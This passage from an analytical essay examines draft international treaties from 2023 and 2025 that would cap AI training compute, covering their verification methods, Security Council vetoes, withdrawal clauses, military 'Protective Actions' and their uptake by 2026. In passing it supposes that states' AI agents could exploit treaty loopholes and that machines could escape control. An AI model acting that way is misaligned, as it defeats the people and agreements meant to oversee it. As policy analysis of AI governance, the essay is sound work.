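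He may have known about the research even though he didn't cite it. The treaty's preamble supports work on "privacy-preserving methods of monitoring compliance", which is close to Shavit's aim. *Taking control* argues that a government could monitor advanced AI because only a few data centres are powerful enough, and Sastry and colleagues made a similar argument at greater length the following year. But the preamble treats verification as a goal for future research, and the 2023 text gives little indication of how anyone could check compliance with the cap it sets.

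Several of the treaty's ideas, including a falling cap and chip tracking, were already in the public calls of March 2023. The treaty added an exact number, a legal form and an annual review, but contained less on enforcement than Yudkowsky's article.

In November 2025, by contrast, Scher and colleagues cited three of the surveys described earlier to explain how verification would work, and much of their Article VII resembles a list of the methods in those surveys. Re-running declared jobs was Shavit's idea, but it reached the agreement through later work. They do not cite his paper, Baker's nuclear study, or the paper by Sastry and colleagues. The early research therefore influenced the agreement indirectly.

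The drafters of the 2025 text also relied on CNAS's estimates of how long secure chips would take to develop. They said they knew of no significant progress since those estimates and judged that two to five more years remained, so they designed the agreement around guarded buildings and people. If secure chips are ever developed, the technical body could allow owners to keep them in more places.

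Scher and colleagues were less careful with some of the research's warnings. Baker's group had concluded that determined states could probably get around the technical layers of verification until those layers were complete. Scher and colleagues cite that report for the claim that verification is practical, and mention elsewhere that the field is "nascent". Someone who read only the main claim would not learn how much work remained.

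The treaties also influenced the research. After working on the 2023 treaty, Wasil invited others to strengthen it and to describe limits on compute in more detail, and within a year he led the first survey of detection methods. Peter Barnett contributed to that survey and later wrote the 2025 agreement with three others, including Scher, who had already written the second survey. The same few people wanted a limit, studied how to check it and drafted it. This does not make their findings wrong, but it fits poorly with the idea that neutral research persuaded drafters a cap would work. Shavit and Baker came closest to being neutral researchers, and neither argued for a cap. Shavit's inspectors could check many kinds of rules about training, and Baker asked only whether verification was feasible.

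Another part of the 2025 text draws on export controls. By then the United States had spent three years restricting sales of AI chips and the machines that make them. Scher and colleagues call these controls an especially relevant precedent for their rule against sending chips to countries outside the agreement. They could probably have written that rule, and the plan to trace existing chips through sales records, without the research on training transcripts.

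Growing concern about AI also encouraged the drafting. People draft treaties when they think someone may want one, and both texts open with long lists of scientists and company leaders who fear a catastrophe. The research most clearly influenced how drafters proposed to tell a forbidden training run from permitted work inside a known data centre, a question Yudkowsky had left unanswered in March 2023. It had much less influence on what they proposed should happen to a violator.

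### What happens after someone is caught

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their methods for detecting secret violations "do not prevent overt violations". For those, they turn to export controls, sanctions and force.

Under the 2023 treaty, the parties would report suspected developers of highly dangerous AI to the Security Council and settle disputes among themselves by peaceful means. The draft has no clause on sanctions. The United States and China, the two countries most able to break the cap, could each veto a response by the Council, as Russia did to protect Syria. Britain and France also have vetoes.

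The 2025 agreement is much more explicit, but its two leading members can also protect themselves. The Council must agree unanimously before it sends inspectors to a suspected secret site, and again before it finds that a party has broken the rules. If American intelligence found an undeclared data centre in China, China could block the inspection, and the United States could do the same in the opposite case. The drafters modelled these inspections on the chemical weapons treaty, but their version is weaker because that treaty gives the inspected state no right to refuse.

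Other countries must admit the team within 24 hours of the Council's decision, and in the meantime foreign officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. A party may have to accept up to 20 such inspections a year. But the host and the state that requested the inspection must both approve the inspectors, which gives the host another chance to delay unless the lists of names are ready beforehand.

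#### A state that refuses to join

Miotti's draft has no special rules for countries that don't sign. They could train whatever they liked, although members might report them to the Security Council. The draft by Scher and colleagues would normally deny non-members AI chips and the equipment to make them, while members could keep theirs under supervision. The coalition could also impose sanctions and stop non-members from renting chips.

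This might well persuade a small country that imports its chips and has little hope of building a leading model alone, but it can't force the United States or China to take part. The drafters accept this and regard both countries as essential from the start. They estimate that if the United States paused without China, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips but could hardly join a treaty that China leads. The drafters found a precedent in nuclear safeguards. Taiwan does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear plants through an arrangement with the United States. China has tolerated that arrangement for decades, but it might demand more for an industry on which the whole agreement depends.

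#### A state that expels the inspectors

The 2023 treaty creates no inspectorate, so the parties would have to negotiate one before the question of expelling inspectors could arise. The 2025 agreement would require a state that expelled inspectors to turn off the chips they could no longer check, but that state alone would control the power switch. The draft mentions chips that the Council could disable remotely, but these would need years of development, and a founding member could veto the order to disable them.

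An expulsion would not automatically justify force either. The agreement presumes that an unauthorised run above the cap aims at superintelligence, which would permit military action, but the other parties need credible evidence that such a run is under way or imminent. An expulsion removes the people most likely to supply that evidence, so governments would have to guess, as they have about Iran's uranium since 2025.

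#### A state that goes on training

A party that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. These deadlines are short by diplomatic standards, but they leave enough time for a large training run. On the drafters' assumptions, 100,000 H100s would reach the cap in less than three hours. In five days they could perform more than 4 × 10²⁵ operations, about twice as many as it took to train GPT-4.

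Dozens of models had passed the cap by 2025 without disaster, so passing it is not the same as building superintelligence. The important interval is the time a state would need to get from the cap to something truly dangerous, and nobody knows how long that is. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it may be too short as long as large numbers of chips exist. They write that destroying the chips and their factories might extend it to a decade or more, but they were unwilling to give up the benefits of existing AI.

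If diplomacy fails, Article XII lets any party take "Protective Actions" without asking the Council first. These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The attacking state must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not use the attack to take territory or change a government. The other parties agree not to retaliate. The Council reviews the action afterwards, but an attacker with a seat on the Council could veto any finding against itself.

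This is Yudkowsky's March 2023 proposal with safeguards added, and it has a weak basis in existing law. The draft cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack. Members could waive their own right to object, but not that of a country outside the agreement, because a treaty does not normally bind states that have not accepted it.

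Using force against another nuclear power would be very dangerous even if it were legal. In practice, a government that caught its main rival cheating could impose sanctions or abandon the cap too. Abandoning the cap, as in the earlier example of two states, is a deterrent for a government that fears a race, but it also ends the agreement.

#### A state that leaves

Both drafts allow a party to withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, a formula from older arms control treaties. Under the 2023 text, the party's obligations end after six months. The 2025 text requires a year's notice, during which the party must hand over or destroy all its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. After withdrawing, it can still be a target of Protective Actions.

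A government that believed its supreme interests were in danger would be very unlikely to disarm first. American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, so for the United States the clause would mean dismantling one of its largest industries. Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to withdrawal are "challenging" in practice and note that sanctions did not stop North Korea. They suggest stronger measures: switches that let each side permanently shut off the other's clusters, licences that need several governments' signatures, or placing important data centres in third countries. They left all of these out of the agreement, which makes it easier to sign but also much easier to abandon.

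### The case that the drafts are still utopian

Someone who accepts every method in the surveys can still doubt that governments would ever sign a treaty, and the drafters' own admissions support that doubt. Scher and colleagues write that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to halt AI development. A related draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its drafters say that they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law.

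They reply that leaders' opinions can change quickly and that a text should be ready when they do. But the text is the easiest part to prepare in advance. If a crisis came tomorrow, governments would have draft articles on chip monitoring but no finished system to carry them out, so they would have to shut down much of the industry or trust one another. The need to be ready is therefore an even better reason to build and test the inspection equipment now.

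*Treaty-Following AI*, a legal article, argues that the main hurdles to agreements on advanced AI include intrusive monitoring that states may find hard to accept and loopholes that states or their AI agents could exploit. It proposes designing AI agents to refuse instructions that would break a treaty. That might reduce the need to monitor every use of a model, but someone would still have to verify that a rival's agents had the required design, which looks no easier than verifying a training run.

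Cold War missile inspections, which defenders of the drafts can cite, are a better precedent for access to buildings than for access to code. An inspector who reads a company's training code learns much of what the company wants to protect.

Because of the veto, an agreement led by two rivals can't punish either of them unless the other goes outside its procedures, and critics may reasonably say that this is no enforcement at all. The drafters' best answer is that neither side can win the race. MIRI's *Summary* calls it a coordination problem, in which nobody benefits from building machines that escape control. This is the assurance game described earlier, in which each government needs inspections mainly to be sure that the other is complying.

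If leaders came to believe this, the veto would matter less, because neither would want to cheat while the other complied. But if they still thought that superintelligence could bring a decisive and lasting advantage, as Daley fears, no clause in either draft would restrain them. The drafts therefore depend on a belief they cannot create. Scher and colleagues more or less accept this, since they present the agreement as meant for leaders who already recognise the danger.

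Critics may object just as strongly to the agreement working as written, because Article XII permits an attack on "credible evidence" and governments have been badly wrong about such evidence before. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. A data centre full of ordinary servers could look like a forbidden one from outside. The requirement to publish a justification would make a mistake easier to expose, but only after the attack.

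A repressive government could also use the power to watch researchers, read training code and close data centres. The drafters recognise this but argue that an uncontrolled race is worse, because it might leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. This argument may persuade someone who thinks superintelligence is near and that its owner could control it, but anyone who doubts either point would be accepting a definite loss of freedom to prevent one that might never happen.

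A partial agreement could still be worth having. Most of the critics' case concerns two great powers that distrust each other. A coalition that registered chips, paid whistleblowers and denied exports to outsiders could make forbidden training difficult for companies and small states. That would achieve less than either treaty promises, but it might be useful, especially if the two powers had their own reasons to hold back.

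### Uptake by scientists and governments

Scientists took up parts of this programme before the longer draft existed. In October 2023, participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together Chinese and Western researchers, called for mandatory registration, outside audits and procedures for immediately shutting down unsafe AI (IDAIS, 2023). At their Venice meeting in September 2024, they also called for independent research on verification. These requests are compatible with a compute cap but do not amount to one, since a government can register and audit large models without forbidding any.

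*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews the treaty ideas published since 2023, including that year's drafts and a plan from the campaign group PauseAI, and recommends a treaty with conditional restrictions. By July 2026 there was a body of work on such treaties. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites the 2023 and 2025 texts and concentrates on the purpose of such agreements and how states would leave them, which the drafts cover in the least detail.

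Governments have made much less progress. Scher and colleagues sketch a path that starts with joint declarations, hotlines and shared information about AI. The United States and China would next give each other advance notice of large training runs and confidential figures on their data centres. They would not negotiate a cap or test ways to check how chips are used until the third stage. The AI dialogue that the two countries announced in September 2026 belongs at the beginning of that path. The American chip-tracking measures of the same year are further advanced, but they serve export control, not mutual verification.
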